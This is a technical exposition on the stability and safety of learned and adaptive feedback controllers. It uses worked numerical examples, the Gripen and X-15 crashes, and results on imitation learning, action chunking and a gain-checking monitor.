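The claim about critical controllers concerns reliability. Stein estimated that even very good electronic equipment fails about once in 1,000 to 10,000 hours, so aircraft carry several copies of the controller and follow the majority. This takes three copies to tolerate one failure and five to tolerate two. Voting becomes difficult when the controller adapts during operation, because each copy receives slightly different sensor noise and their internal estimates eventually drift apart by more than any set threshold. Feeding all copies identical data prevents the drift but doesn't protect against design errors they share, so if one copy of a neural network chose a wrong action, the others would choose it too.

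### The Gripen crashes

Limits on how fast an actuator can move are as dangerous as limits on how far it can move. Stein simulated the X-29 with a limit on the speed of its control surfaces. Small commands produced a large but harmless overshoot. Once commands were large enough to keep the surfaces moving at their maximum speed, slightly larger commands made the simulated aircraft diverge. The speed limit makes the surfaces lag behind their commands, and a correction that arrives late enough in an oscillation adds to the motion it should oppose.

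The Swedish JAS 39 Gripen fighter, which was also unstable without its controller, crashed in this way twice. A prototype crashed while landing in February 1989. Saab redesigned the control software, but a production aircraft crashed in August 1993 during a display over central Stockholm. The pilot, who had flown about 50 displays in the Gripen, ejected unhurt.

Statens haverikommission's *Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993), the official report, reconstructed the second crash from flight recorders. As the pilot rolled out of a slow left turn, the aircraft rolled faster than he expected. When he corrected, the control surfaces reached their maximum speed. The delay between his stick movements and the aircraft's response then grew, and his next corrections fell out of step with the aircraft's motion. The stabilising software used the same surfaces as the pilot, and stabilising the aircraft soon required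 more movement than they could provide. About 2.5 seconds after leaving the turn, the aircraft was uncontrollable.

No component failure contributed to the crash. Statens haverikommission described a "cliff effect", in which the aircraft behaves normally until the pilot loses control without warning. The warning light for control surfaces moving at maximum speed had a delay of about a second and came on only after control was lost. Engineers knew that a pilot could force the aircraft out of control, but they judged the margin sufficient because they thought no pilot would steer that way. The investigators found this judgement reasonable but thought that the known effects of surface-speed limits should have prompted a deeper analysis. They also found that test pilots moved the stick less in the simulator than in flight, so the simulations covered milder commands than the aircraft would receive.

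Saab's next repair restricted the commands. FlightGlobal reported that the new software had 11 filters, which limited the effect of stick movements as the surfaces approached their maximum speed. This keeps the aircraft away from the states and commands for which its stabilising software has no capacity left. It also costs some agility, and Stein noted that Bode's theorem limits what any such redesign can gain. (He made a similar comparison with the Chernobyl reactor, whose control rods moved too slowly.)

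### From a stable loop to an undamaged plant

People sometimes argue that a loop is stable and that the plant will therefore not explode or crash. The conclusion follows only with five further premises:

1. The plant starts inside the region of attraction.
2. The disturbances stay within the bound that the proof assumes.
3. The model holds at every state the plant passes through.
4. The proved bound on the state lies inside the *safe set*, the states that break no physical limit.
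5. The state includes the quantity that does the harm.

Each of them can fail while the stability proof remains correct.

The trouble with the starting state is that the usual test examines only small deviations, and it does not determine how small they have to be. Consider the loop

x₁′ = −x₁ + x₁²x₂,  x₂′ = −x₂.

Near zero, the product x₁²x₂ is negligible, and both variables decay like e^(−t). If both start positive, the outcome depends on whether their initial product, x₁x₂, is below 2. From x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1.9, x₁ rises to about 2.3 and then decays to zero. From x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2.1, x₁ becomes infinite after 1.5 units of time. If the initial product is exactly 2, x₁ grows exponentially. The starting state matters long after the plant is switched on, because a shock or a sensor fault can put the plant in a new state, and the loop then has to recover as if it had started there.

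A disturbance slightly larger than the assumed maximum can remove the bound entirely. Suppose the small plant has its action limited to 2 and uses u = −0.5x, but the largest disturbance rises from 1 to 1.5. The linear formula gives a new bound of 1.5/0.3, or 5. But under a constant push of 1.5, the state climbs through 1.5, 2.55, 3.29 and 3.80 to 4.16, where the actuator has reached its limit, and then grows without bound. With the same actuator, the controller u = −1.2x would have kept the state within 1.5, because it applies more of the available action while the state is still small.

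In some nonlinear loops, the state can grow without bound however small the disturbances are. Teel and Hespanha construct such loops in *Examples of GES systems that can be driven to infinity*. Without disturbances, the state returns to rest exponentially fast from every starting point, but arbitrarily small disturbances that decay exponentially can drive it to infinity.

Errors in the model have a similar effect. Suppose the small plant's true coefficient is 1.3 instead of 1.2, an error of 8%. Without disturbances, u = −0.5x still works, because each step multiplies the deviation by 0.8. But with the action limited to 2, a constant disturbance of 1, the largest allowed, takes the state past 4 in eight steps, and then it diverges. In the Gripen's simulations, the error was instead in the model of the pilot.

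The proved bound may also be larger than the plant can tolerate. The van der Pol oscillator from the previous section stays bounded, but it keeps oscillating with an amplitude of about 2, so it would exceed a limit of 1.5 twice in every cycle. Even a loop that settles perfectly can do damage before it settles, because an ultimate bound restricts the state only after some time has passed. In El Mabsout's oven example, staying below 400°F at all times is a safety condition, and settling at 200°F is a stability condition. An oven that overshot to 450°F before settling would be stable but unsafe.

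A proof may also leave out the quantity that does the harm, like the hidden mode in the previous section. For example, a robot may stay exactly on its path while a person walks into it. *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (Kim, 2026) shows that a robot that can stop instantly is safe among fixed obstacles because it can always stand still, but that standing still among moving obstacles may cause a collision. Any safety proof for moving obstacles therefore needs an assumption about how fast they can move.

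### An invariant set inside the safe set

The fix for these failures is to find a set of states that contains the plant's starting state, lies entirely within the safe set, and is *invariant*. A set is invariant if the closed loop, starting from any state in it, stays in it under every permitted disturbance. The plant then never leaves the set, so it never breaks a limit.

Suppose that the small plant fails at a deviation of 3, its action cannot exceed 2 in size, the disturbance is at most 1, and the engineer knows only that the coefficient lies between 1.2 and 1.3. The controller u = −1.2x, cut off at 2, makes the range from −3 to 3 invariant. Up to a deviation of about 1.67, the action cancels nearly all of the state, and the next deviation is at most 1.17. Above that, the action is at its limit, and the next deviation is at most 1.3 × 3 − 2 + 1 = 2.9. The range is not invariant under u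 = −0.5x, even if the coefficient is exactly 1.2, because a state of 3 can move to 0.7 × 3 + 1 = 3.1.

This calculation also removes a circularity. An engineer usually trusts a model only within some range, but has to use the model to show that the state stays in that range. If the invariant set lies inside the range, the model holds at any state in the set, so the next state is also in the set, and the same argument applies at every later step. The calculation treats uncertainty about the model like a disturbance.

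If the harmful quantity is missing from the state, the engineer has to add it or find out how far it can differ from a quantity already in the state. If the hottest point in the small reactor can be 0.5 degrees above the measured temperature, the range has to shrink to ±2.5. That range is also invariant, because the largest possible next deviation is 1.3 × 2.5 − 1 = 2.25. These fixes don't work for some quantities, such as metal fatigue. Fatigue only accumulates, so no invariant set can keep it below its limit forever, and the engineer has to replace the part after a fixed time.

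The safe set itself is seldom invariant. Suppose a robot is at distance p from a wall, moving towards it at speed v, with a maximum deceleration of a. Every state with p above zero is free of collision, but the robot needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, so only states with p at least that large can remain safe. At 3 metres per second, with a maximum deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the robot needs 2.25 metres to stop. If it is one metre from the wall at that speed, it is still in the safe set, but no controller can prevent the collision.

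*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) calls the collision-free states the "constraint set" and uses "safe set" for a subset in which some controller can keep the state. Readers therefore need to check which meaning a paper uses. The largest such subset contains every collision-free state except the doomed ones. For a robot that follows a fixed motion rule, *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) proves that every other invariant set of collision-free states lies inside the largest one. A supervisor that steps in only at the edge of this largest set therefore interferes as little as a correct supervisor can. Smaller invariant sets are also safe, but they exclude states from which the robot could have recovered.

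*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), which concerns safety software for an F-16 jet, distinguishes two properties of a set of states. A set is *control invariant* if some suitable controller keeps the state in it, and *forward invariant* if the closed loop with a given controller does. For a learned controller, the property to prove is forward invariance, because control invariance shows only that some controller could keep the state in the set, and that may not be the controller installed.

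Kim argues that many published safety proofs are circular because they assume that a safe controller exists. His example is a robot that starts at the wall and moves towards it at the speed of light. A theorem that assumes a safe controller exists is still true, but it does not apply to this robot because no controller could keep it safe. Kim also rejects two common substitutes for a proof. Other rewards can outweigh a training penalty for unsafe states, and a million successful trials do not show that the next one will succeed. The Gripen pilot's 50 or so earlier displays were the same kind of evidence as those trials.

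Even a correct proof of invariance depends on assumptions about how large the disturbances can be, how wrong the model can be and which quantities can do harm. Someone still has to establish these, but the proof makes them explicit, as numbers that an engineer can check against measurements.

### Safe without settling

A system can be safe without its state coming to rest. An oven whose thermostat lets the temperature vary between 190°F and 210°F never settles, but it stays far below 400°F. The loop x′ = x − x³ + w from the previous section has an unstable rest point, but it is safe under disturbances of up to 6 if the plant tolerates deviations of up to 2 and starts within that range.

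Kim describes an even simpler case, a robot that moves only when commanded. With fixed obstacles, the command "do nothing" keeps it safe forever, although it never reaches its destination. He warns that some demonstrations of safe controllers use such robots, for which avoiding collisions is easy. Success in these demonstrations is weak evidence that a controller would keep a vehicle with momentum safe.

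Settling helps with unforeseen shocks, because invariance alone does not guarantee that a state pushed out of the set will return. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) points out that an asymptotically stable set is always invariant and also draws back states from a region around it. In the small plant with a coefficient of 1.2, an action of at most 2 and disturbances of at most 1, the range ±5 is invariant under u = −1.2x, but a constant outward push makes a state of 5.1 diverge. From any start strictly inside ±5, the same controller brings the state to within ±1 and keeps it there. Once the state has settled, an unexpected shock of 3 would take it no further than 4, and it would return.

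## How a controller trained in advance can lose the bound

Many learned controllers are deployed *frozen*, meaning their parameters stop changing when training ends. A frozen controller is a fixed rule, so an engineer could in principle find an invariant set for it, as for u = −1.2x above. But a neural network has no short formula from which to calculate that set, and the engineer usually has only a measurement of how closely the network matched a good controller on recorded states. This measurement supports a bound only if the match is as close at the states the closed loop reaches.

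### Learning error as a disturbance

Suppose a network imitates u = −0.5x on the small plant, and its action never differs from −0.5x by more than d. If e(t) is the difference at step t, the closed loop is

x(t+1) = 0.7x(t) + e(t) + w(t).

The error enters the equation as a disturbance does. If its size is at most d and there is no other disturbance, the state settles within d/0.3 of zero. With other disturbances of size up to 1, the limit is (1 + d)/0.3, so an error of 0.1 raises the limit from 3.3 to 3.7. The state need not settle at zero. For example, a network whose action is always 0.1 too high holds the reactor a third of a degree too hot.

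The calculation is valid only if the error stays below d at every state the loop reaches, but an engineer can check only a limited range of states. If that range runs from −r to r, the state cannot leave it as long as 0.7r + d + 1 is at most r. For r = 5, this allows an error of up to 0.5.

Nakamura-Zimmerer, Gong and Kang (2021), in *Neural network optimal feedback control with enhanced closed loop stability*, prove a version for nonlinear plants in continuous time. They compare the network with an optimal controller and make three assumptions:

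- Under the optimal controller, the state returns to its operating point exponentially fast.
- Within a distance r of that point, the slopes of the optimal loop's equations change only gradually from one state to the next.
- The network's action is a continuous function of the state.

Let δ be the largest difference between the two controllers' actions anywhere within the distance r. According to the lemma, if δ is below a threshold δ⁺, every trajectory that starts close enough to the operating point eventually stays within r × δ/δ⁺ of it. The threshold depends on the plant and is proportional to r. For a given r, halving δ therefore halves the ultimate bound. The lemma applies only when the learning error is the only disturbance.

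δ is hard to measure in practice because it is a maximum over infinitely many states, and a test samples only some of them. Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues trained networks to control a simulated fluid-like system with 64 state variables and two actions, which is unstable without control. They trained ten networks at each of five training-set sizes, from 8 to 128 trajectories. They then measured each network's error on 66,060 test points and ran it from 100 random starts at the edge of the training region. More accurate networks were stable more often, but some very accurate ones still failed, including one that followed the optimal trajectory until about time 15 and then diverged.

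Random testing can miss the fault. If each test point has probability q of landing in a region where the network is badly wrong, N independent points all miss it with probability (1 − q)ᴺ. For q of one in a million and N = 66,060, that is 94%. Such a region can be wide and still be hard to hit. In 64 dimensions, a box half as wide as the test region in every direction fills only about 5 parts in 10²⁰ of the test region's volume.

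The same researchers improved stability by changing the network's design. They started from the best linear controller for small deviations, u = −Kx, and had the network add only a correction. They subtracted the network's value at the operating point so that the correction is zero there. The plant can then rest at that point, and the linear part dominates nearby. Every controller of this design, including some with very low accuracy, returned the state to the operating point from all 100 starts. That is good evidence for the design, though a controller that fails from 3% of starts would still pass such a test about one time in 20.

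### Beyond the training data

A network can also match the good controller perfectly on its training data and still lose the bound outside that data. Suppose the training data for the small plant cover only deviations of up to 5. Within that range, the network's action is exactly −0.5x. Beyond it, the action has a constant size of 2.5 and always pushes the state towards zero.

For x above 5 and no disturbance, the loop is x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) − 2.5. At x = 12.5, the action cancels the plant's growth of 0.2 × 12.5, so the state stays constant. A state on either side moves away from 12.5, and its distance from that point grows by 20% at each step. From 12, the state falls slowly, to 11.9 and then 11.78, re-enters the training range after 15 steps and decays to zero. From 13, it rises to about 20 after 15 steps and 131 after 30.

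With disturbances of up to 1, the state is guaranteed to return only from below 7.5, because a constant outward push can cancel 1 of the 2.5. Above 17.5, the state cannot return even with a constant inward push of 1. Between those levels, the outcome depends on the disturbances.

The actuator can push harder than 2.5, but the network never commands it to, so the thresholds are the same as with an actuator limited to 2.5.

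Average test error does not reveal any of this. A second network might continue along −0.5x beyond 5 and so return the state from every start. Both networks have zero error on test data from the training range. Adding a few larger states to the test barely helps. If one test state in 10,000 is 13, the flat network's error of 4 there raises its average error to only 0.0004. Normal operation doesn't reveal the threshold either, because the state stays within 3.3.

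Flat extrapolation is a realistic assumption for networks built from units whose output levels off, such as the hyperbolic tangent. Networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and the input itself for positive ones, eventually continue in a straight line. The training data do little to determine the slope of that line. On the small plant, a state that starts far enough out diverges if the slope is between −0.2 and zero, or below −2.2.

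### Compounding errors in imitation

In the flat example, something outside the controller had to push the state beyond the training data. A controller that imitates an expert can leave the training data through its own mistakes. A small error takes the state slightly off the expert's path, where the recordings are a poorer guide to the right action, so the next error may be larger. Researchers call this *compounding error*.

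It is easy to assume that a stable plant would prevent this. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that it may not. They assume a deterministic expert and a plant whose equations are smooth and unknown to the learner. They also assume a strong form of stability. For any two trajectories x and x′ with inputs u and u′,

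‖x(t+1) − x′(t+1)‖ ≤ Cρᵗ‖x(1) − x′(1)‖ + C Σ ρᵗ⁻ᵏ‖u(k) − u′(k)‖,

where the sum runs over the steps k from 1 to t, C is at least 1, and ρ is between 0 and 1. This is input-to-state stability for the gap between two trajectories, with old differences fading exponentially. It holds both for the plant alone and for the plant with the expert.

Their proof rests on two plants that look identical in the expert's recordings but need opposite corrections. With one choice of their constants, the plants are

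A: x₁(t+1) = 1.5x₁ + 0.75x₂ + u₁,  x₂(t+1) = −0.75x₁ + u₂

B: x₁(t+1) = −0.875x₁ + 0.75x₂ + u₁,  x₂(t+1) = u₂.

Both plants are stable without control. In plant A, a positive x₁ grows at first, but it drives x₂ negative, and x₂ then pulls x₁ back. Suppose the recordings contain only states with x₁ = 0. In those states, the experts for both plants choose u₁ = −0.75x₂ and u₂ = 0, which cancels the effect of x₂ on x₁. An imitator that copies this correctly also removes the feedback that stabilised plant A.

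The imitator needs some response to x₁, say u₁ = ax₁ − 0.75x₂, but the recordings give no information about a. In plant A, x₁ is multiplied by 1.5 + a at each step, so stability requires a between −2.5 and −0.5. In plant B the factor is a − 0.875, so a must lie between −0.125 and 1.875. No value satisfies both. With the best compromise, x₁ still grows by about 19% a step in one of the plants, which turns an error of 0.001 into 5.4 after 50 steps. Applying no control would keep both plants stable, but it would not imitate the recorded control.

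The full theorem adds a nonlinear region in which the imitator cannot avoid a small first error. It covers any learning method that returns a "simple" controller, meaning one that is smooth, looks only at the current state and, if it acts randomly, adds the same kind of randomness everywhere. For any such method, there is a plant and an expert for which the error in operation is at least a constant times 1.05ᴴ times the error achievable on the expert's data, up to a fixed ceiling. H is the *horizon*, the number of steps the controller runs. At 200 steps, 1.05ᴴ is about 17,000. The result concerns the worst plant in a family, so it does not predict that imitation usually fails, but it does mean that a stable plant, a stable expert and a small fitting error are not enough to guarantee a small error in operation.

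If the plant is unstable without control, the result is no longer limited to simple controllers. Simchowitz and colleagues prove growth of 2ᴴ, again up to a ceiling, for every *non-interactive* method, meaning one that learns from recordings alone and can neither try out its controller nor ask the expert questions. This holds even if the controller is random, abrupt or dependent on the whole history. If the expert never strays in some direction, the recordings don't show how to come back from it, and the learner can no longer rely on the plant to recover by itself.

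This theorem applies only to states with many components, at least 43 for a horizon of 100 steps, so it does not cover the small plant. In one dimension, a controller can try each alternative in turn. For example, the plant might be either x(t+1) = 1.2x + u or x(t+1) = −1.2x + u, with nobody knowing which. Alternating between u = −1.2x and u = 1.2x then brings the state to zero within two steps.

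In simulations of the stable but difficult plant, the error on held-out expert data fell during training while the closed-loop cost rose. An engineer who stopped training at the lowest held-out error would have chosen one of the worse controllers. Random actions did worse than the learned controllers at first but better in the end, because the plant damped their effects. Diffusion policies, which generate an action by gradually removing noise from random numbers, did better than ordinary imitation. They improved further when they executed four or eight actions in a row without new state measurements, and the error no longer grew exponentially. The plant was designed to make simple imitation fail, so the experiments illustrate the mechanism but don't show how common it is.

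### Committing to several actions at once

An *action chunk* is a sequence of actions that a controller chooses together and carries out without new measurements. Using measurements less often can improve stability because feedback, which normally helps correct errors, is also how an imitator's errors build on each other.

The faulty controller u = 0.2x destabilizes the stable plant x(t+1) = 0.9x + u. When applied at every step, it makes the deviation x grow by 10% each time. If the controller instead plans ahead using a wrong model of the plant, with a coefficient of 0.5 instead of 0.9, the deviation in the model shrinks by 30% a step, so the planned actions are 0.2x, 0.14x, 0.098x and so on. When the controller carries out a chunk of ℓ actions before measuring again, the real deviation is multiplied by 2 × 0.9^ℓ − 0.7^ℓ. This factor is 1.1 for one action, 1.01 for five, 0.95 for six and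 0.80 for eight. Chunks of six or more actions therefore make the loop stable, although both the controller and its model are still wrong.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove this in general. The plant must be stable without control, in the strong sense defined above, and the learned controller must be stable in the model it implicitly plans with, which need not be accurate. Chunks above a certain length then make the real loop stable, and the total error in operation is at most a constant times the error on the expert's data, however long the run. The required length grows only with the logarithm of the plant's and controller's constants. The benefit comes from carrying out long sequences, so predicting them is not enough.

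Planning actions in chunks makes an unstable plant harder to keep bounded. In the small plant, a controller with a perfect model could plan the actions of u = −0.5x eight steps ahead. A constant disturbance of 1 would then go uncorrected for eight steps and take the state from zero to 16.5. Over repeated chunks the state would reach 17.5, compared with 3.3 under step-by-step feedback. If the plant's true coefficient is 1.3 but the plan assumes 1.2, the deviation grows by about 41% per eight-step chunk even without disturbances, whereas step-by-step feedback would shrink it by 20% per step.

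The experiments by Zhang and colleagues show the same split. On a simulated task in which a robot arm hangs up a tool, slightly longer chunks raised the success rate sharply. In that task, the learned controller sends target positions to a fast conventional controller, whose inner loop stabilizes the system that the learned controller acts on. On the Half-Cheetah running robot, which has no such inner loop, chunking made performance much worse.

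More recent measurements cast doubt on how often the condition holds. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) introduces small action errors at individual states and tracks them, both while the robot finishes a chunk and when it replans. Errors clearly shrank at few states, and they grew at many of the states where the growth rate could be determined. The measured rate also depends on how long the error is tracked, since an error may grow at first and then level off. These findings suggest that designers have to train recovery from errors explicitly, but they do not settle the best chunk length, which also depends on factors such as the time and computation replanning takes.

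### Recordings that include recovery

A designer can teach a controller to recover by disturbing the expert while recording it. In the earlier imitation example, the unstable imitator u = −0.15x stayed within 0.035 of the expert, u = −0.5x, on calm recordings. If the designer adds noise of size up to 1 to the expert's actions, the recorded states can reach 3.3, where the same imitator would be wrong by nearly 1.2. An imitator that stays within 0.035 of the expert at a state of 3.3 must have a gain between about 0.49 and 0.51, which is safely stable.

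For this method, Zhang and colleagues prove that the error in operation grows at most in proportion to the length of the run, even if the plant is unstable without control. The plant, the expert and the learned controller must be smooth, the loop with the expert must be stable, and the noise must not be too large. Two details matter:

- The recording must contain the action the expert intended, without the noise. Training on the noisy actions was catastrophic in their Half-Cheetah experiment.
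- Some of the recordings must be free of noise, because in a nonlinear plant the noise shifts the average path away from the one the expert would follow.

The noise does not have to excite every direction equally. Control errors enter through the actuators, just like the noise, so the directions in which errors grow fastest also receive the most data. This is why the method can work despite the theorem on unstable plants, which applies only to recordings of an undisturbed expert. But some experts, including many model predictive controllers, are not smooth, and the researchers doubt that equal noise in all directions suits highly dexterous robots. On a real reactor or car, someone also has to decide how much noise is safe to add.

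In the older remedy, DAgger (short for data aggregation), the learned controller runs and makes mistakes, the expert supplies the correct action for the states it visited, and the designer retrains it on the enlarged data set. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes DAgger as the standard method for reducing compounding errors. DAgger requires an expert who is available during training and a plant that survives the controller's early attempts.

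Human experts find DAgger awkward because control alternates between them and the learner. According to *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026), the expert's actions take effect only some of the time, so the expert gets little feedback on them. In the variant HG-DAgger, the human takes over when the system looks unsafe and hands back control afterwards. The data then depend on how large an error the human accepts before intervening. Wang and Kantor (2026) point out in *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* that long interventions can also take the system far from the states the learner would visit.

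Wang and Kantor combine correction with noise. They estimate the learner's typical errors from the spread of its predicted actions, then generate practice recoveries from states displaced by about that much. In simulations of a robot arm reaching an engine lever in a narrow space, this method did as well as the best noise level found by trial and error. The expert in these tests was a planning program with full information about the scene, so the results are weak evidence about human correction.

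In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, noise added once, before any training, performed about as well as DAgger on the Half-Cheetah. None of these methods covers states that neither the expert nor the learner reaches during data collection. In the flat example, correction during normal operation would not change the action beyond 5, no matter how many rounds were run.

### Average reward and rare divergence

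Reinforcement learning replaces the expert's actions with a reward, and developers usually compare policies by their total reward per episode, averaged over many episodes. Suppose one policy scores 90 in every episode. Another scores 91 but diverges in one episode in 1,000 and scores zero in that episode. Its average is 90.9, so it ranks higher, and it would still rank higher at any divergence rate below about 1.1%. If 10,000 vehicles each drove one episode a day with this policy, about ten would lose control every day.

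These cases can barely affect the average penalty because designers often limit how much a diverging episode can lose, either by capping the penalty at each step or by ending the episode once the state leaves some range. If the flat network starts one episode in 10,000 at 13 and the penalty is at most 1 per step, that episode loses at most 100 over 100 steps, which adds at most 0.01 to the average. An uncapped squared penalty would make the divergence obvious, because the squared deviation after 100 steps, averaged over all episodes, is about 170 billion.

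Simchowitz and colleagues analyse an extreme case, which they present as a way around their own theorem. On the small plant without disturbances, their controller would choose between u = −1.2x and u = 1.2x at random, with equal probability, at each step. The next state is then either 0 or 2.4x. If the deviation starts at 0.001, one run in 1,024 has not reached zero after ten steps, and its deviation is 6.3. After 20 steps, about one run in a million has not reached zero, and its deviation is 40,000. The average deviation across all runs grows by 20% a step. But if the penalty is the deviation capped at 1, the average penalty never exceeds 0.004.

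The guarantees for imitation have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues measure the error in operation as an average over runs, with each step's contribution capped at 1. If this error is 0.01, at most one run in 100 strays from the expert's path by 1 or more, but the figure does not limit how far that run strays. Their result for noisy recordings bounds only this average, while their result for action chunks also establishes that the closed loop is stable.

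Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues measured controllers that diverged despite a low average error, though this was error in the action, not a measure of reward. They rejected a controller as unstable if it failed in even one of the 100 runs. They left unstable controllers out of their cost comparison because a diverging run can accumulate an infinite cost.

Running more episodes is a slow way to find rare failures. If a policy diverges in one episode in 10,000, a test of 1,000 episodes has a 90% chance of showing no divergence. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 episodes without a failure, drawn from the same conditions as real operation. Choosing the starting states deliberately can take far fewer episodes. A single run of the flat network starting from 13 exposes a fault that 30,000 ordinary episodes might miss. With one state variable, a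 tester can find such a start by trying a few large values, but with 64 it takes a systematic search or a formal check of the network.

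## Controllers that go on learning while they run

Unlike a frozen controller, one that goes on learning in operation can adapt when a catalyst ages or a tyre wears. But a fixed matrix no longer describes its closed loop, so the eigenvalue test cannot establish that the state stays bounded. Even if every version of the controller passes the test, the changes from one version to the next can make the state diverge.

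### Two stable controllers that diverge when they alternate

The small plant is too simple to show this effect, because its closed loop multiplies the state by a single number at each step. If a learning program changes the gain k at every step but keeps it between 0.5 and 1.9, that number is at most 0.7 in absolute value. The deviation then shrinks by at least 30% a step, whatever the order of the gains.

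Matrices do not combine so simply. Ng and Kim give an example with two state variables and two controllers, which produce these closed loops:

D₁: x₁(t+1) = 0.9x₁, x₂(t+1) = 10x₁ + 0.9x₂

D₂: x₁(t+1) = 0.9x₁ + 10x₂, x₂(t+1) = 0.9x₂.

Both matrices have eigenvalues of 0.9, so each loop is stable on its own. Under D₁, a deviation of 1 in x₁ drives x₂ up to about 39 after nine or ten steps. x₂ then decays because it does not feed back into x₁. D₂ has the same effect with x₁ and x₂ swapped.

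Alternating between the two controllers creates a feedback loop between x₁ and x₂. From x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, one step of D₁ gives 0.9 and 10, and one step of D₂ then gives 100.81 and 9. The state grows more than a hundredfold every two steps and exceeds 10¹⁰⁰ after 100 steps.

Slower switching gives each excursion time to die out. A short calculation shows that, with regular alternation, the state still grows slightly over a full cycle if each controller runs for 62 steps at a time, but shrinks if each runs for 63. However, Ng and Kim cite a proof that whether the state stays bounded can be undecidable even for two fixed gains and a single initial disturbance, meaning that no algorithm answers the question correctly for every pair of matrices.

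### A monitor for proposed gains

Since a general test is out of reach, Ng and Kim use a stricter one that is easy to compute. At each step, a learning program of any kind proposes a gain matrix, and a monitor either accepts it or keeps the previous one.

The monitor measures each matrix by its largest *singular value*, the greatest factor by which the matrix can lengthen any vector. The stretching factor of a product of matrices never exceeds the product of their individual stretching factors, a bound that eigenvalues don't obey. The monitor requires that any N consecutive steps, taken together, shrink every vector by at least a fraction ε. Requiring a factor below 1 at every step would be too strict, because it would rule out D₁ and D₂, which both have a stretching factor of about 10.1 even though either is acceptable if it stays in use.

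Suppose that the proposed gain would give the closed-loop matrix D. The monitor computes N products:

- D times the last N − 1 matrices in use,
- D² times the last N − 2 matrices,
- and so on, up to Dᴺ.

It accepts the gain only if the stretching factor of every product is at most 1 − ε. The first product applies after the new gain has been in use for one step, the second after two, and the last after N or more.

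When the monitor accepts a gain, it checks the product of the closed-loop matrices over a window of N steps, for every number of steps the gain could have been in use. Every window therefore shrinks any vector to at most 1 − ε of its length. The effect of a disturbance shrinks by at least that factor every N steps, and the state is the sum of the effects of all past disturbances, so its size stays below the sum of a geometric series.

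In the first experiment, the learning program proposed a switch between the two controllers at every step, with N = 150, ε = 0.1 and Gaussian disturbances of standard deviation 1. The monitor allowed a switch only about every 140 steps, because under the formulas for D₁ and D₂, a 150-step window with one switch passes easily, but a window with two passes only if they are at least about 139 steps apart. In the published plot, which covers the first 100 steps, the first state variable stays between about −2 and 4.

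In their second experiment, Ng and Kim simulated a Boeing 747 in cruise flight, with sideslip, bank angle, yaw rate and roll rate as its state. Two sensors alternated as the more accurate one, and a learning program estimated how noisy each was so that the controller could weight them properly. An unplanned bug gave the program a small chance at each step of overshooting zero and reporting a negative variance, which is impossible. The standard design software then returned a gain of zero for the measurements, so the controller ignored its sensors and the simulated aircraft went into growing oscillations. When the bug occurred with the monitor in place, the monitor rejected the faulty gains and the state stayed small.

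Testing would have been a poor way to find this bug. Ng and Kim point out that showing convincingly that 100 aircraft can each fly safely for 10,000 hours would take a million hours of flight tests.

The monitor slows learning down, but Ng and Kim prove that it will accept every proposal if the program chooses from a finite set of stable gains and switches between them rarely enough, and if N is large enough. A program that has to react quickly to a change in the plant may have to switch more often than this allows.

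### A bound of about 10¹⁶⁰

Ng and Kim's theorem establishes bounded-state stability in the full sense. The bound in the proof is

‖x(t)‖ ≤ c₁ × (1/ε) × N × (1 + ψ′)ᴺ,

where c₁ is the largest disturbance and ψ′ is an upper limit on the stretching factor of any closed-loop matrix the program may propose. For D₁ and D₂, ψ′ is at least about 10.1. With N = 150 and ε = 0.1, the bound is then 10 × 150 × 11.1¹⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁶⁰ times the largest disturbance. (Ng and Kim do not work out this number; it follows from their formula by arithmetic.) If disturbances never move a reactor's temperature by more than a thousandth of a degree, the theorem guarantees that the temperature stays within 10¹⁵⁷ degrees of its operating point.

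The bound is so large because the proof allows the state to grow by the factor ψ′ at each step within a window, and the actual loop cannot sustain that growth. A direct calculation for the two matrices gives a more useful figure. Under D₁, a constant disturbance of 1 in x₁ takes the state to x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 1,000. If the monitor then allows a switch to D₂, x₁ climbs to about 39,000 before it decays.

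That is far below 10¹⁶⁰, but it would still wreck most plants. Ordinary noise is also enough to cause large deviations. In the first experiment, a controller that keeps x₁ within single digits feeds ten times x₁ into x₂ at every step, and the standard deviation of x₂ settles at about 160. At the next switch, a typical value of x₂ sends x₁ to a peak of about 6,000. The plot ends too early to show this peak at the second switch. The loop is stable in the theorem's sense, but a vessel that failed at a deviation of 1,000 would be destroyed within a few hundred steps.

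A small N makes the bound useful. Ng and Kim note that one can often rewrite the state in new coordinates that make N very small, sometimes 1. When N = 1, every step shrinks the state by the fraction ε, and the bound in the new coordinates is c₁/ε, which is ten times the disturbance for ε = 0.1. No coordinates can make every step shrink the state for D₁ and D₂, because alternating between them makes the state diverge.

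At the start, the monitor also requires the matrices A and B that describe the plant and a controller that already stabilises it. If A and B are wrong, so are the products. On the small plant, a monitor set to a coefficient of 1.2 calculates a factor of 0.95 for the gain k = 0.25. If the true coefficient has risen to 1.3, the factor is 1.05, and keeping the old gain does not stop the state from growing. Ng and Kim suggest testing each proposal against every plant the engineer considers possible, but with several candidate plants at each step, the number of products grows exponentially with N.

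### Adaptation and the dynamics a model leaves out

Engineers met these problems long before controllers contained neural networks. The X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft of the 1960s, flew both in thin air, where its control surfaces had little effect, and in dense air, where they had a lot. One of the three aircraft had an adaptive control system, the MH-96, which raised its own gain until it detected a slight oscillation and then held the gain just below that level. On 15 November 1967, after an electrical disturbance and a drift in heading that the pilot did not correct, this aircraft entered a spin at about five times the speed of sound. It came out of the spin, but the control system then went into a sustained pitch oscillation and did not lower its gain as the air grew denser. This prevented recovery, and the aircraft broke up, killing the pilot, Michael Adams.

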